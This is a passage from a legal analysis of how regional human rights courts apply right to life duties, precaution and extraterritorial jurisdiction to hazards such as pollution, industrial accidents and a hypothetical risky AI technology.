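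People who fall ill near a polluted river must link their illness to the pollution, which keeps the right to life from covering every polluted river. The Court wrote of damage already "caused", which suggests it had claims after a disaster in mind. As worded, the requirement makes little sense outside environmental cases, so a court that applied paragraph 120 to AI would presumably ask for a link between the deaths and the AI system.

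The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights used the test twice in General Comment 3, without naming *Osman*. Under paragraph 38, a state is responsible for deaths if the authorities "knew or ought to have known of an immediate threat" and did not take the measures that might have been expected to avoid them. Paragraph 41, on real and immediate risks, covers groups as well as individuals. The Commission did not require environmental damage or say that the people at risk must be specific or identified. On its face, the African wording is therefore the easiest of the three to apply to a danger that threatens a whole population.

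### Acting without scientific certainty

The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against serious or irreversible harm. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. The Inter-American Court made the precautionary principle part of the right to life in paragraph 180 of the environment opinion. It held that states must take effective measures to prevent severe and irreversible damage to the environment where there are "plausible indications" that an activity could cause it, even without scientific certainty.

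The Court cited the United Nations climate convention, which contains the precautionary principle, along with the laws of ten OAS members and rulings by the highest courts of Chile and Panama. It took the phrase about plausible indications from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which said in 2011 that precaution is an integral part of due diligence. The International Court of Justice had been more reserved in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill. It accepted that a precautionary approach might help to interpret their treaty but said that this did not reverse the burden of proof. So a claimant who relies on precaution will probably still have to produce the plausible indications.

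Precaution requires less proof than the ordinary duty of prevention, but the possible harm must be worse. Prevention covers any significant damage, while a footnote to paragraph 180 explains that precaution normally applies only to severe or irreversible damage. The Court worded this inconsistently in the main text, writing "severe and irreversible" in one sentence and "severe or irreversible" in another. "Or" is probably the better reading, since the footnote and the Rio Declaration both use it. A disaster that killed thousands of people would satisfy either version.

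The Court also required "effective" measures, while the Rio Declaration asks only for cost-effective ones. According to another footnote, the usual reference to cost allows the demands on a state to vary with its wealth and technical capacity. The Court did not say whether it meant to drop that allowance. Under its rule against disproportionate burdens, a government would still not have to ban an activity every time someone raises a plausible fear.

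### Can both rules apply?

Under paragraph 120 of the environment opinion, the state's duty arises only when authorities know or should know of a real and imminent danger. The Court cannot have meant this to be a condition for everything else in the opinion. Paragraph 180 covers dangers that scientists have not confirmed, and it would have almost no effect under that condition, because such dangers will seldom count as real and imminent. In paragraph 116, the Court said that the general duties to protect life, which include paragraph 120, must be interpreted in the light of the environmental principles it set out later.

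One way to reconcile the two passages is to treat precaution as a rule about what a government is taken to know. The test in paragraph 120 is what the authorities should have known, and under paragraph 180 a plausible warning is enough to put them on notice. A government then could not excuse itself by saying that experts disagreed. This reading addresses how certain the danger must be, but not how near.

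A fuller explanation is that the passages govern different kinds of measure. Licensing rules, inspections and impact assessments protect people nobody has yet identified, and the Court required them for any activity that "could cause significant environmental damage" (paragraph 149), without mentioning imminence. On this reading, paragraph 120 would apply when officials learn that particular people are in danger, and a court would use it to judge whether the officials should have evacuated a village or closed a plant.

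European law already separates the duty to act on a real and immediate risk from the duty of care over dangerous weapons. In *Kotilainen*, a case about a school shooting in Finland, the European Court did not find that the police should have known of a real and immediate risk to the students. It still found a violation because the police had breached their duty of care over dangerous weapons.

The Inter-American Court has never explained paragraphs 120 and 180 in this way, so the division between them is an inference from its opinion. A government would object that paragraph 120 introduces its conditions with the words "For this positive obligation to arise" and contains no exception for regulation. That is a fair point about the text, but on that reading a state would need to inspect a chemical plant only once the plant was about to explode, which contradicts most of what the opinion says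 about supervision.

### Oil drilling near isolated peoples

The Court applied both rules in one judgment, published in March 2025. The Tagaeri and Taromenane are indigenous peoples of the Ecuadorian Amazon who avoid contact with outsiders. In 1999 Ecuador created a zone for them that was permanently closed to extractive industry, but did not fix its boundaries until 2007, when it also added a ten-kilometre buffer zone. Oil companies worked all around the protected area.

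Contact can kill members of these peoples because they lack immunity to common diseases. They also cannot testify, and scientists cannot study them closely without causing the harm they want to measure. This makes it very hard to prove what an oil project will do to them.

In 2013 Ecuador's National Assembly declared oil production in blocks 31 and 43 in the national interest, excluding the closed zone but not the buffer zone. Government patrols found signs of isolated people south of the blocks in 2018, and in 2019 the state's human rights secretariat warned that work near the buffer zone could affect them. Ecuador gave the Inter-American Court of Human Rights no evidence that officials had considered such information when they granted permits.

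The Court held that Ecuador had to take effective measures against serious or irreversible harm, even without scientific certainty about the effect of the oil projects (paragraph 225). Here the harm was contact itself with the isolated peoples. Ecuador pointed to its codes of conduct for oil companies, but these set out what workers should do after they came across isolated people or signs of them. The Court found that such rules do not satisfy the precautionary principle. It also found that Ecuador had violated the peoples' rights to collective property and self-determination (paragraph 227).

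A safety plan that takes effect only when something goes wrong is therefore not precautionary. By analogy, a government could not meet a precautionary duty on AI just by requiring companies to report accidents.

Precaution also played a part in the finding on the right to life. The Court considered roads, noise, seismic surveys and the danger of oil spills, and noted that Ecuador had again not shown that it weighed these risks before granting permits, contrary to the precautionary principle (paragraph 307). It concluded that the oil industry and related activities had created a severe risk to the peoples' physical survival, and that Ecuador had violated their right to a dignified life under Article 4. But the judges also relied on harm that had already occurred, such as a road that cut across the peoples' routes through the forest, so the judgment does not establish that an unconfirmed risk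 alone is enough to violate the right to life.

The Court applied the real and immediate risk test to the killings of isolated people. Members of the neighbouring Waorani people killed between 12 and 26 of them in 2003 and between 30 and 50 in 2013. Other attackers killed an unknown number in 2006. The 2013 attack was revenge for the deaths of two Waorani elders. Local people had told the authorities about the plans, and a church mission and a local foundation had emailed the interior minister to propose compensating the elders' family to calm the situation. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *For the First Time, the I/A Court H.R. Rules on the Scope* (2025), a press release on the judgment, explains that Ecuador knew an attack was imminent but did not respond in a way that took account of Waorani culture and could have prevented it.

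The Court applied the test more broadly to the earlier attacks. Nobody had warned of a particular raid in 2003, but the Court inferred the danger from conditions that had lasted for years, including illegal logging, settlers moving in and a protected zone without boundaries. It found that a 1997 report by the Inter-American Commission had put Ecuador on notice. Under its general rule, what officials know about the context helps determine whether a risk is real and immediate (paragraph 330). A claimant could use this rule where several warning signs point to a danger but nobody can predict the date or the place.

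Auz (2025), in *The Justiciability of the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the judgment turned precaution from an aid to interpretation into a duty that a state can breach. Judges Sierra Porto and Pérez Goldberg disagreed with this part of the ruling. Sierra Porto objected that the Court relied on non-binding United Nations guidelines and applied precaution to areas where nobody had yet drilled. He feared that the state would have to prohibit all activity in any part of the country that isolated people might one day visit.

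His concern is reasonable, but the Court did not order a ban on that ground. It faulted Ecuador for ignoring sightings and failing to show any preventive measures. A government can correct both failures without stopping every project.

Pérez Goldberg objected that earlier cases had applied precaution only to the rights to life, personal integrity and health, and that the majority had not explained how it could apply to property. This objection would not hurt a claimant in an AI case, who would be relying on the right to life. The claimant could also rely on the 2023 judgment on the La Oroya smelter, in which the Court held that a state may not use uncertainty about the particular health effects of pollution as a reason to postpone preventive measures.

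### The European Court loosens its test

For more than thirty years, criminal groups dumped, buried and burned waste, some of it hazardous, in the area around Naples and Caserta in southern Italy known as the *Terra dei Fuochi*, or Land of Fires, according to Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025). About 2.9 million people live in the affected area, where investigators have recorded higher cancer rates and polluted groundwater, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping* (2025).

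The residents who complained could not prove that the waste had made any one of them ill, because cancer has many causes. Under a strict version of *Osman* they might have lost. In *Cannavacciuolo* (January 2025), the European Court unanimously found a violation of the right to life. It treated the risk as serious and imminent because the residents had lived for a long time in places that the Italian authorities had identified as polluted. The general danger had been known for years, so Italy had to protect the residents even though its effect on any particular person was uncertain. The Court held that an important part of that duty was to investigate the risk and assess its nature and level.

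FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* (2025) describes this as the first violation of Article 2 that the European Court has found in a case on environmental pollution. The earlier judgments against Turkey and Malta concerned similar hazards, an explosion at a rubbish tip and asbestos at work, but both Article 2 findings followed actual deaths.

In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to carry out general measures, including a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring body and a public information platform. The European Court still makes such orders less often than the Inter-American Court does.

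The European Court rejected complaints from campaigning associations and from people who lived outside the municipalities that Italy had officially listed as affected. Living in a listed municipality largely took the place of medical proof. Claimants could not rely on residence in this way if the danger had no officially mapped area.

The European Court had also relied on the precautionary principle before, in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), which concerned sodium cyanide from a gold mine. *Tătar* applied the principle under Article 8, on private and family life, and *Cannavacciuolo* applied it to the right to life.

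According to Auz, the remaining difference is that the European Court uses precaution to lower the threshold for a real and imminent risk, while the Inter-American Court treats it as a separate obligation. In practice, the difference depends on what is uncertain. In the European case, Italy knew that toxic waste was dangerous, and the doubt was about whom it had harmed. Under paragraph 180 of the Inter-American Court's environment opinion, a state must also act when it is uncertain whether an activity is dangerous at all, if there are plausible indications that it is. The Inter-American rule therefore applies earlier, but only to severe or irreversible environmental damage. Its clearest statement is in an advisory opinion, whereas the European ruling is a binding judgment on the right to life.

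General Comment 3 contains no precautionary principle. The Bamako Convention, the hazardous waste treaty that the African Court used in the Abidjan case, contains one, but a claimant would also need to rely on the Charter to apply the principle to other industries.

### Three invented hazards

Suppose a state knows of three dangers: a dump that is poisoning people nearby now, a factory with a 1-in-1,000 chance of exploding each year, and a new technology that experts give a 0 to 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster within a decade. The table shows the probable result under each test.

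| Test | Dump | Factory | New technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Osman* | Met | Arguable | Probably not met |
| Europe after *Cannavacciuolo* | Met, without proof of individual illness | Arguable | Probably not met, though a duty to investigate is arguable |
| Environment opinion, paragraph 120 | Met if the victims show a causal link | Arguable | Probably not met |
| Environment opinion, paragraph 180 | Met if the damage is severe, but hardly needed | Adds little, because the odds are known | Met if the indications are plausible and the damage is environmental |
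| General Comment 3 | Met | Arguable | Probably not met |

The dump is the simplest case. The danger is present, the victims live nearby and the authorities know about it. The main dispute would be over causation, which is easier to establish in Europe after *Cannavacciuolo*. In the Americas, a claimant could cite La Oroya to show that doubt about the cause of particular illnesses does not excuse delay.

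The factory's small annual risk of an explosion adds up to about 1 per cent over ten years and almost 5 per cent over fifty. If an explosion would kill half the people living next door, each of them has a 1-in-2,000 chance of dying from one every year. Britain's safety regulator has long treated 1 in 10,000 a year as the most that industry should normally impose on a member of the public. So a claimant could show that the risk is well above what a careful state accepts.

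It is harder to say whether the risk is "immediate". Like the Istanbul tip, the factory could explode on any day. But the methane at the tip was an uncontrolled hazard that experts had told the authorities to deal with, while a factory may be operating exactly as its licence allows. A court might therefore refuse to order the state to close it or move the neighbours. The state would still have to license and inspect the factory and reduce the risk where it reasonably could, because those duties do not depend on an imminent explosion. The Court based its fireworks judgment against Brazil on missing inspections and did not require an estimate of how likely an explosion was.

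The new technology may pose no danger, but if its risk is 10 per cent a decade, that is ten times the factory's, and at 5 per cent it is five times as high. Yet the legal claim is weaker than the one over the factory under the real and immediate risk test, because a government can argue that some experts put the chance at zero and that the disaster may depend on versions of the technology that nobody has built. That argument is much weaker if the technology already in use could cause the disaster.

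Paragraph 180 fits this hazard best. A claim can still succeed when the range of expert estimates includes zero, since precaution exists for cases where experts disagree, but the range alone does not prove it. Judges would want to know why some experts say 10 per cent, and a described mechanism, test results or a smaller accident would count for more than a survey of opinions. Stating an estimate's uncertainty openly does not weaken it as evidence under the climate opinion's criteria for the best available science.

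A claimant who got that far would have to address the Court's reference to environmental damage. If the feared disaster would poison rivers or destroy crops, paragraph 180 applies directly. If it would kill people but leave the environment intact, the claimant would have to argue that the Court derived precaution from the duty to protect life, so it would be odd to protect people only when the environment is also at risk. That argument is strong, but no regional court has yet accepted it.

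Even then the state would not have to ban the technology. Which measures count as effective depends on the danger, and when the odds may be anywhere between 0 and 10 per cent, the obvious first step is to find out more. A government could require developers to test their products, give independent experts access to the results and delay the riskiest uses until the range narrows. A European claimant could also ask for such an investigation, by arguing that *Cannavacciuolo* should extend from known dangers to suspected ones.

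## When does a state answer for deaths beyond its borders?

A victim has a human rights claim only against a state that owed them a duty, however well proven the danger was. Suppose a chemical plant leaks gas across a border and kills people in the next country. Their own government owes them protection but cannot inspect the plant. Whether the state that can inspect it also owes them human rights duties depends on jurisdiction, which the Inter-American, African and European bodies define differently.

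### Control over territory and control over a person

Human rights bodies first found jurisdiction abroad in cases about soldiers, police and prisons. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights grouped its case law under two main tests.

A state has jurisdiction over foreign territory that it effectively controls, usually after military action. It must then secure all the Convention rights there. The standard example is northern Cyprus, where Turkey has kept troops since 1974.

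A state has jurisdiction over a person abroad when its agents hold that person in their power, as Turkish agents did when they took custody of the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan in Kenya in 1999. The state must then secure only the rights relevant to that person's situation. The Inter-American Commission reasoned in much the same way when it held Cuba responsible for four deaths after a Cuban military jet shot down two small civilian planes in international airspace in 1996.

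Killing from a distance is harder to classify. In April 1999 NATO aircraft bombed a television station in Belgrade, killing 16 people. The European Court refused to hear the relatives' case, *Banković*, in 2001. It feared that accepting the case would bring anyone harmed by a European state's act, anywhere in the world, within that state's jurisdiction. In 2021, in *Carter v. Russia*, the Court found that Russia did have jurisdiction over Alexander Litvinenko, whom Russian agents had poisoned with radioactive polonium in London. It reasoned that a state may not do on another state's territory what it could not do on its own.

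The European Court now says that control over a person can include "isolated and specific acts of violence involving an element of proximity". Putting poison in a teapot met that test, but firing a missile from a plane did not. Carillo Santarelli and Roa Sanchez (2024) write that one could call this case law "erratic".

European law also recognises a narrower jurisdictional link for investigations. If a state opens its own criminal inquiry into a death abroad, that alone may oblige it to investigate properly. This may give relatives answers, but it does nothing to prevent the death.

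None of this helps the victims of the chemical plant, because no soldier or agent crossed the border, and the state where the plant stands did not detain the victims or control the land they lived on.

### How the Inter-American Court reached a third test

The Cartagena Convention obliges Caribbean states to control pollution in a defined area of sea. Colombia proposed treating that area as a zone of "functional jurisdiction", where states would also owe human rights duties. The Inter-American Court rejected this in paragraphs 88 to 93 of its environment opinion. The treaty's parties had drawn the zone to control pollution, and a person's location inside it did not show that any particular state had authority over that person.

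The Court then developed its own test, starting from the wording of the American Convention. Article 1(1) protects everyone "subject to" a state's jurisdiction. An early draft had covered people "in their territory and subject to their jurisdiction", but the conference that adopted the Convention in 1969 deleted the reference to territory. The Court concluded that the drafters had meant to widen protection (para. 77).

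The European Convention has a similar drafting history. Its drafters replaced people "residing within" a state's territory with people "within their jurisdiction". But in *Banković*, the European Court took the change as a way to include visitors and other non-residents who were on the territory. The two courts' disagreement therefore comes more from how the judges read the treaties than from the treaties' words.

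The Inter-American Court still called jurisdiction abroad exceptional and said judges should interpret it narrowly (para. 81). It noted that the older cases mostly concerned soldiers and security forces and differed from the situations Colombia asked about. It turned to environmental law for cross-border pollution.

International law has long restricted what a state may allow in its own territory. In 1941 arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, that damaged farms in the United States. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships in the Corfu Channel, because Albania must have known of them and gave no warning. States owe these duties to each other, so the Inter-American Court still had to explain why a state would owe anything to individuals across the border.

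It explains in paragraphs 94 and 101 that every party to the American Convention promises to protect the people within its own jurisdiction. If one party lets harm from dangerous activities cross its border, its neighbour may be unable to keep that promise. A state must therefore avoid cross-border environmental damage that could affect the rights of people outside its territory.

The Court therefore concluded that when cross-border damage violates someone's rights, that person is under the jurisdiction of the state of origin if a causal link connects the violation to what happened on that state's territory (para. 101). It reasoned that the state of origin has effective control over the activities and is in a position to prevent the harm (para. 102). Verfassungsblog (2026) describes the Court as the first international human rights tribunal to base jurisdiction on control over domestic activities.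 The English barristers Feria-Tinta and Milnes welcomed the opinion as a milestone that reorients international environmental law.

The victims of the chemical plant could use this test. They could seek redress even if the plant was operating lawfully, because under paragraph 103 the duty to compensate does not depend on whether international law prohibits the activity. But the Court added that not every harmful effect makes a state responsible, so the victims would still have to show a lack of due diligence.

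The Court was less clear about people who are in danger but not yet harmed. Paragraph 101 applies "when transboundary damage occurs", which suggests that jurisdiction begins with the harm, but paragraph 102 places "potential victims" under the jurisdiction of the state of origin. Paragraph 102 fits the opinion's purpose better, because a duty to prevent harm would mean little if the state owed it only after the harm had happened. A government would still argue that nobody abroad can bring a complaint before harm occurs.

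### Many states, one harm

The 2017 test works for harm with one source and one state of origin, such as a leak from an industrial plant. Greenhouse gases come from every country and mix in the atmosphere, so the Inter-American Court had to adapt the test in its climate opinion.

According to ELAW, the Court said in paragraph 295 that climate damage is "by definition" transboundary because it never stays within the state that helped to produce it. Citing the environment opinion, the Court held that victims of such damage come under the jurisdiction of the state where it began and of any state that helped to produce it, if a causal link connects that state's part to the violation.

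A state therefore need not be the only source of a harm, or even the main one, and several states can owe duties to the same victim. A government cannot avoid responsibility just by pointing to the others. But every state emits greenhouse gases, so if any contribution is enough, jurisdiction abroad is no longer the exception that the Court described in 2017. The requirement of a causal link would have to limit it. The Court also said that national judges should be able to presume part of that link in climate cases, and if judges used the same presumption to decide jurisdiction, hardly any limit would remain.

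### Is a causal link enough?

The Court stated its test in two sentences of paragraph 104(h) that do not quite match. Under one, people abroad come within the state's jurisdiction if a causal link connects something done on its territory to the effect on their rights. Under the other, jurisdiction depends on the state's "effective control over the activities" that caused the damage. A reader could conclude that causation is enough and control only explains why, or that a claimant has to prove both.

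It usually makes no difference whether jurisdiction requires control over the hazardous activity as well as causation, because a government normally controls what happens on its own land. It would matter for a factory in an area held by rebels. If causation is enough, the people whom the factory poisons across the border are within the state's jurisdiction, and the government must show that it did what it reasonably could. If control is also required, the case ends before anyone examines the government's efforts.

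The sentence in the climate opinion does not mention control, which favours requiring causation alone. But the Court also told judges to interpret jurisdiction abroad restrictively, and a pure cause-and-effect test is what the European Court had feared in *Banković*. Both points favour requiring control as well.

The United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child required both causation and control when it borrowed the test in *Sacchi and Others* (2021), a complaint by sixteen children against Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey over climate change. The test required a causal link between the state's conduct and the harm, effective state control over the sources of the emissions, and harm that was reasonably foreseeable. The children satisfied it, but the Committee dismissed their complaint because they had not first gone to the national courts. The Committee's version is probably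 safer for a claimant to plead, since a claimant who meets it would also meet a test of causation alone.

The causal link also has two versions. In paragraph 101 it runs from the activity to the victim, so the plant's gas must have killed the people. In paragraph 103, on responsibility, it runs from the state's act or omission to the damage, so a missed inspection must have contributed to the leak. It is easier to prove that gas killed someone than that an inspection would have prevented the leak. A claimant should need only the link to the activity to establish jurisdiction, and would have to address the state's omission when arguing that the state was at fault.

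### Does the power to regulate count as control?

Companies run most hazardous activities, so the test would achieve little if it covered only those a state runs itself. A government could argue that the words "effective control" have this narrow meaning. The International Court of Justice used the same phrase in 1986, when it decided that the United States did not answer for all the acts of the Nicaraguan rebels it had armed and financed. The Court required control over the particular operations in which the violations occurred. Under that standard, a state would not control a chemical plant merely by licensing it.

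The two courts were answering different questions, however. The International Court of Justice had to decide whether the rebels' acts counted as acts of the United States. The Inter-American Court's test is whether the state was in a position to prevent a company's leak, and the leak need not count as the state's own act. A government that can inspect a plant, fine its owner or close it is in that position.

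Two further reasons support counting the power to regulate as control. The environment opinion requires states to supervise private companies, and this duty would make no sense for people abroad if the test excluded private activities. A narrow meaning of control would also reward neglect, because a government that did not inspect companies could claim that it did not control them.

In *Sacchi*, the Committee on the Rights of the Child held that a state effectively controls emissions if it can regulate the activities that cause them and enforce its rules. Maria Banda, who was counsel in the proceedings that led to the Inter-American Court's 2017 advisory opinion, reads that opinion similarly in *Inter-American Court of Human Rights' Advisory Opinion on the Environment*, published by the American Society of International Law. She says the Court essentially redefined effective control to concern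 a state's domestic activities rather than a foreign territory or person. The Court appears never to have decided a contested case on this point.

The phrase "in a position to prevent" could still exclude some cases. A government may have a law on paper but no way to learn that a particular firm is doing something dangerous. A court could say that the government lacked effective control, or that it had control but no reason to know of the risk. The second answer is better because it lets the court ask whether the government should have looked for the risk.

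The test also starts from activities on the state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. It less clearly covers a company with its head office in one country and a plant in another. Banda notes that the Court observed a growing expectation that states regulate their companies' activities abroad, but the Court did not make this part of its jurisdiction test.

### The limits that critics looked for

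The most detailed criticism, *A New Extraterritorial Jurisdictional Link Recognised by the IACtHR* on EJIL: Talk!, approves of the test in principle but argues that the Court left out three limits.

The Court referred to significant environmental damage but did not say how serious the effect on a person abroad must be. It also did not say which rights the test covers. It discussed life and personal integrity, but its general conclusions could extend to property or to social rights, which states must protect to different levels according to their means. Neither omission matters much for a claim about deaths, because death is the most serious effect possible and the right to life is plainly covered.

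The third omission does matter, because the Court required a causal link without saying how close it must be. Other bodies have asked for a "direct and immediate" cause or for "sufficiently proximate" effects. The Inter-American Court's only comparable phrase is the real and immediate risk in paragraph 120, which it used to define the duty to protect life, not jurisdiction. Banda notes that later cases will have to settle the nature of the causal link.

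A leak that kills people downwind is closely enough linked to the deaths on any definition. The case is harder when the death also depends on another person's decision, as when a criminal fires an exported gun. Judge Pérez Manrique thought a state could answer for deaths abroad in that situation, but the Court has not held that the 2017 test covers it.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, offers one way to fill the gap. In its 2018 general comment on the right to life, it extended states' duties to people abroad when the states' activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable" impact on those people's right to life. It applied the same idea to companies based in a state's territory. The Inter-American Court could adopt that limit without changing the rest of its test. The word "direct" might exclude harm that a criminal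 deliberately causes, but a claimant could reply that such harm is sometimes the most foreseeable result.

During the proceedings, Argentina had warned the Court against widening the older case law. Its concern was reasonable, because governments cannot easily plan for duties whose reach they cannot predict. The lack of a stated limit also hurts claimants, who cannot tell in advance whether a court will hear them.

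### The African Commission's sliding scale

The African Charter has no clause limiting its rights to people within a state's jurisdiction. Under Article 1, the parties recognise the rights and undertake to give effect to them. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights therefore had more freedom when it addressed deaths abroad in paragraph 14 of General Comment 3.

It separated two duties. A state "shall respect" the right to life of individuals outside its territory, without any condition, so its agents may not kill unlawfully anywhere. It also has "certain obligations to protect" their lives from others. Their nature depends on several factors, which the Commission introduced with "for instance":

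- whether the state has jurisdiction, or effective authority, power or control, over the perpetrator, the victim or the victim's rights;
- whether it effectively controls the territory where the victim's rights are affected;
- whether it engages in conduct that it could reasonably foresee would result in an unlawful death.

The older tests are only two of several factors here. Those tests determine whether a state owes any duty, but the factors also determine what kind of duty it owes. For example, a government with a lot of power over a killer and none over the victim might have to regulate and prosecute the killer, but not provide the victim with medical care.

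Control over the perpetrator is the factor that most easily fits the chemical plant. The company is on the state's territory and subject to its laws, so the state has authority over it even without any contact with the victims. The Commission did not require environmental damage or define a causal link, so as written this is the broadest of the regional formulas. However, "perpetrator" describes a murderer or a militia better than a company whose valve failed. Paragraph 41, which sets out a broader duty to protect people from unintended harm, supports including the company.

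The foreseeability factor is harder to apply. It concerns the state's own conduct, so a government would argue that leaving a company alone is not conduct. International law generally treats an omission as conduct where there was a duty to act, but the claimant must first show that duty. Granting a licence is an easier case because the state has acted. If officials approved the plant after engineers told them it would leak, the victims could rely on this factor directly.

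Paragraph 18 adds a duty that applies after a death. States "must" hold companies accountable for causing or contributing to arbitrary deaths in their territory or jurisdiction. "Home States", where companies have their legal base, "should" ensure accountability for violations that those companies commit or contribute to abroad. The rule for home States is weaker because it uses "should", and it concerns accountability for past deaths, not prevention. But it covers companies that operate in another country, a situation that the Inter-American test leaves uncertain.

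The Commission's home-state rule helps Africans only when the company is also based in Africa. It would have done little for the victims in Abidjan, because Trafigura's main offices were in Europe and European states are not parties to the African Charter.

### What the African Court has decided

There is very little case law on paragraph 14, and none of it concerns a private hazard. The closest decision on jurisdiction is *Democratic Republic of Congo v. Republic of Rwanda* (2025), the first case between states that the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights heard (Magliveras 2026, *In the First Inter-State Application, the African Court*).

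The Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Rwanda of supporting the M23 rebels in North Kivu, in the east of the country, and of sending its own troops there from November 2021. Rwanda replied that the African Court could hear only cases about events on the accused state's territory. It acknowledged that the European Court had gone further, but argued that states' duties under the African Charter are narrower because the Charter, unlike the European Convention, does not mention jurisdiction. The African Commission, however, had treated the Charter as applying abroad.

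The Congolese government argued that it was enough for the events to take place on the territory of any state that had accepted the Court, and that otherwise a state could commit violations in a neighbouring country and never answer for them.

The African Court rejected Rwanda's objection on 26 June 2025. It cited its 2022 judgment in *Mornah*, in which a Ghanaian campaigner accused eight African states of failing the people of Western Sahara. The Court had noted in that case that the Charter sets no territorial limit and that the duty "to protect or at least, not to violate human rights" extends beyond a state's borders. In the Rwandan case, it added that people under the power or effective control of a state's forces abroad are protected.

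Relying on reports by United Nations experts, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights then found that Rwandan troops had taken part in an armed conflict on Congolese territory and had affected the fighting. It concluded from this that Rwanda's exercise of jurisdiction abroad "cannot be contested" (para. 170).

The African Court applied the older tests more loosely than the European Court does. Taking part in a war does not by itself put any particular person in an army's power, and for that reason the European Court in 2021 largely excluded the active fighting between Georgia and Russia from Russia's jurisdiction. The African Court did not explain how it got from taking part in a war to having power over particular people. It also did not cite General Comment 3 in its reasoning on territory, although paragraph 14 would have given it a more direct argument.

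The Rwanda ruling helps only a little with the chemical plant. It confirms that the Charter's duties do not stop at the border, but it concerned soldiers whom a state had sent abroad. It also covered only jurisdiction and admissibility, leaving Rwanda's responsibility for a later judgment. The remark in *Mornah* about a duty to protect is more useful, but the Court found no violation in that case, so it is still unclear how much a state would have to do. The African Court's pending opinion on climate change could be its first chance to decide whether a state that controls a company at home has duties to people abroad.

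### Why the European Court refused

*Duarte Agostinho* raised the same question before the European Court. Six Portuguese applicants, born between 1999 and 2012, sued Portugal and 32 other states. Forest fires in 2017 had killed more than sixty people less than an hour's drive from some of the applicants' homes. The applicants argued that all 33 states contributed to climate change by allowing emissions at home, exporting fossil fuels, importing goods whose production causes emissions, and letting their companies extract or finance fossil fuels overseas.

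On 9 April 2024, the day it ruled on the older Swiss women's case, the Court declared the whole complaint inadmissible. It found that only Portugal had jurisdiction, because the applicants lived there. The claim against Portugal failed because the applicants had not first used the Portuguese courts, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Other States*.

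According to Cornerstone Barristers' *Duarte Agostinho v Portugal*, the Court said in paragraph 184 that it had "consistently rejected" jurisdiction based only on a decision's impact on someone abroad. In an earlier case, for instance, Belgium refused visas to a Syrian family who had applied at its embassy in Beirut. The refusal plainly affected them, but the Court held that it did not bring them within Belgium's jurisdiction.

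The Court then accepted that states have ultimate control over public and private activities on their territory that produce emissions, and that there is a causal, though complex, relationship between those activities and harm to people in other countries. These are the two facts that matter most in the Inter-American test, but the Court held that they did not entitle it to create a new ground of jurisdiction. The Court knew of the 2017 opinion and of *Sacchi*, but they used a concept of jurisdiction that its own case law did not recognise.

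The applicants also argued that the other states controlled their interests, such as their health, without physically controlling the applicants themselves. The Court answered that jurisdiction requires control over the person. The African Commission had taken the opposite position, listing control over "the victim's rights" as a factor.

The Court's main worry was that almost anyone harmed by climate change, anywhere in the world, could sue any European state. Governments would be unable to foresee the extent of their duties, and the Convention would become a global climate treaty that no state had agreed to.

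### How good are its reasons?

The strongest argument is about consent. States joined a regional treaty, and a court that greatly extends its reach may lose their cooperation. But European states had also agreed, in other treaties and in customary law, not to let their territory be used to harm their neighbours. The Inter-American Court relied on existing obligations of this kind and extended their protection to individuals.

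A state's duties do not grow with the number of people who can complain, which answers the fear that those duties would be unlimited. EJIL: Talk! had already made this argument in reply to *Banković*. Under the 2017 test, a state answers for failing to take reasonable care on its own territory, where it has full power to act. It does not guarantee the safety of everyone its activities affect. One proper inspection of the chemical plant protects people on both sides of the border. However, a government that took every reasonable step might still have to defend itself against thousands of foreign claims.

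The worry also applies mainly to climate change, where every state contributes to every victim's harm. An accident has one or a few states of origin and a much smaller group of victims. A claimant could ask the European Court to distinguish *Duarte Agostinho* on that ground, but when the Court said that jurisdiction requires control over the person, it did not limit that statement to climate cases.

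The Portuguese applicants could also have sued their own government at home, since it shared responsibility for the emissions. The victims of the foreign chemical plant cannot do this, because their government did nothing wrong and cannot enter the plant. If the state of origin owes them nothing either, no state answers for their deaths under human rights law. Their government could bring a claim against its neighbour under general international law, but that would be a diplomatic decision the families do not control.

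The Litvinenko judgment supports the same conclusion. After *Öneryıldız*, a state may not neglect a rubbish tip that threatens its own residents. If it also may not do across the border what it could not do at home, it is hard to see why it may neglect a plant whose gas drifts abroad. The European Court would reply that Litvinenko concerned agents who deliberately killed one man at close range. That difference is real, but it explains only why Russia's conduct was worse, not why people abroad harmed by a state's neglect should have no claim.

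The comparison below applies the three formulas to a private hazard. The entries on companies are partly inference, because no regional court has tested the broader formulas on such a case.

| | Inter-American Court (2017 and 2025) | African Commission, General Comment 3 | European Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people abroad are owed protection | An activity that the state of origin controls causes the harm; for climate damage, a contribution is enough | Depends on control over the perpetrator, the victim, the victim's rights or the territory, and on foreseeably lethal conduct, among other factors | Exceptionally, when the state controls the foreign territory or the person |
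| A company at home whose activity kills abroad | Probably covered, if the power to regulate counts as control | Probably covered, if the company counts as a perpetrator | Not covered |
| A company from the state operating abroad | Unsettled | The home state should ensure accountability | Not covered as a rule |
| Main uncertainty | How close the causal link must be | What the "certain obligations to protect" include | Whether the Court would treat a single accident differently from climate change |

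## Which states are bound, and how firmly?

The Inter-American and African rules protect people abroad more than the European rules do, but a victim can use them only against a state that has accepted them. The most capable AI models come mainly from companies in the United States, which never ratified the American Convention, and China, which belongs to none of the three regional systems.

### Parties, courts and withdrawals

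| Treaty | Parties | States under the regional court | Who may sue there |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Convention | 23, or 24 with Venezuela | 20, or 21 with Venezuela | The Inter-American Commission or a state |
| African Charter | 54 | 34 | The African Commission or a state; individuals and organisations against seven states only |
| European Convention | 46 | 46 | Any victim, or a state |

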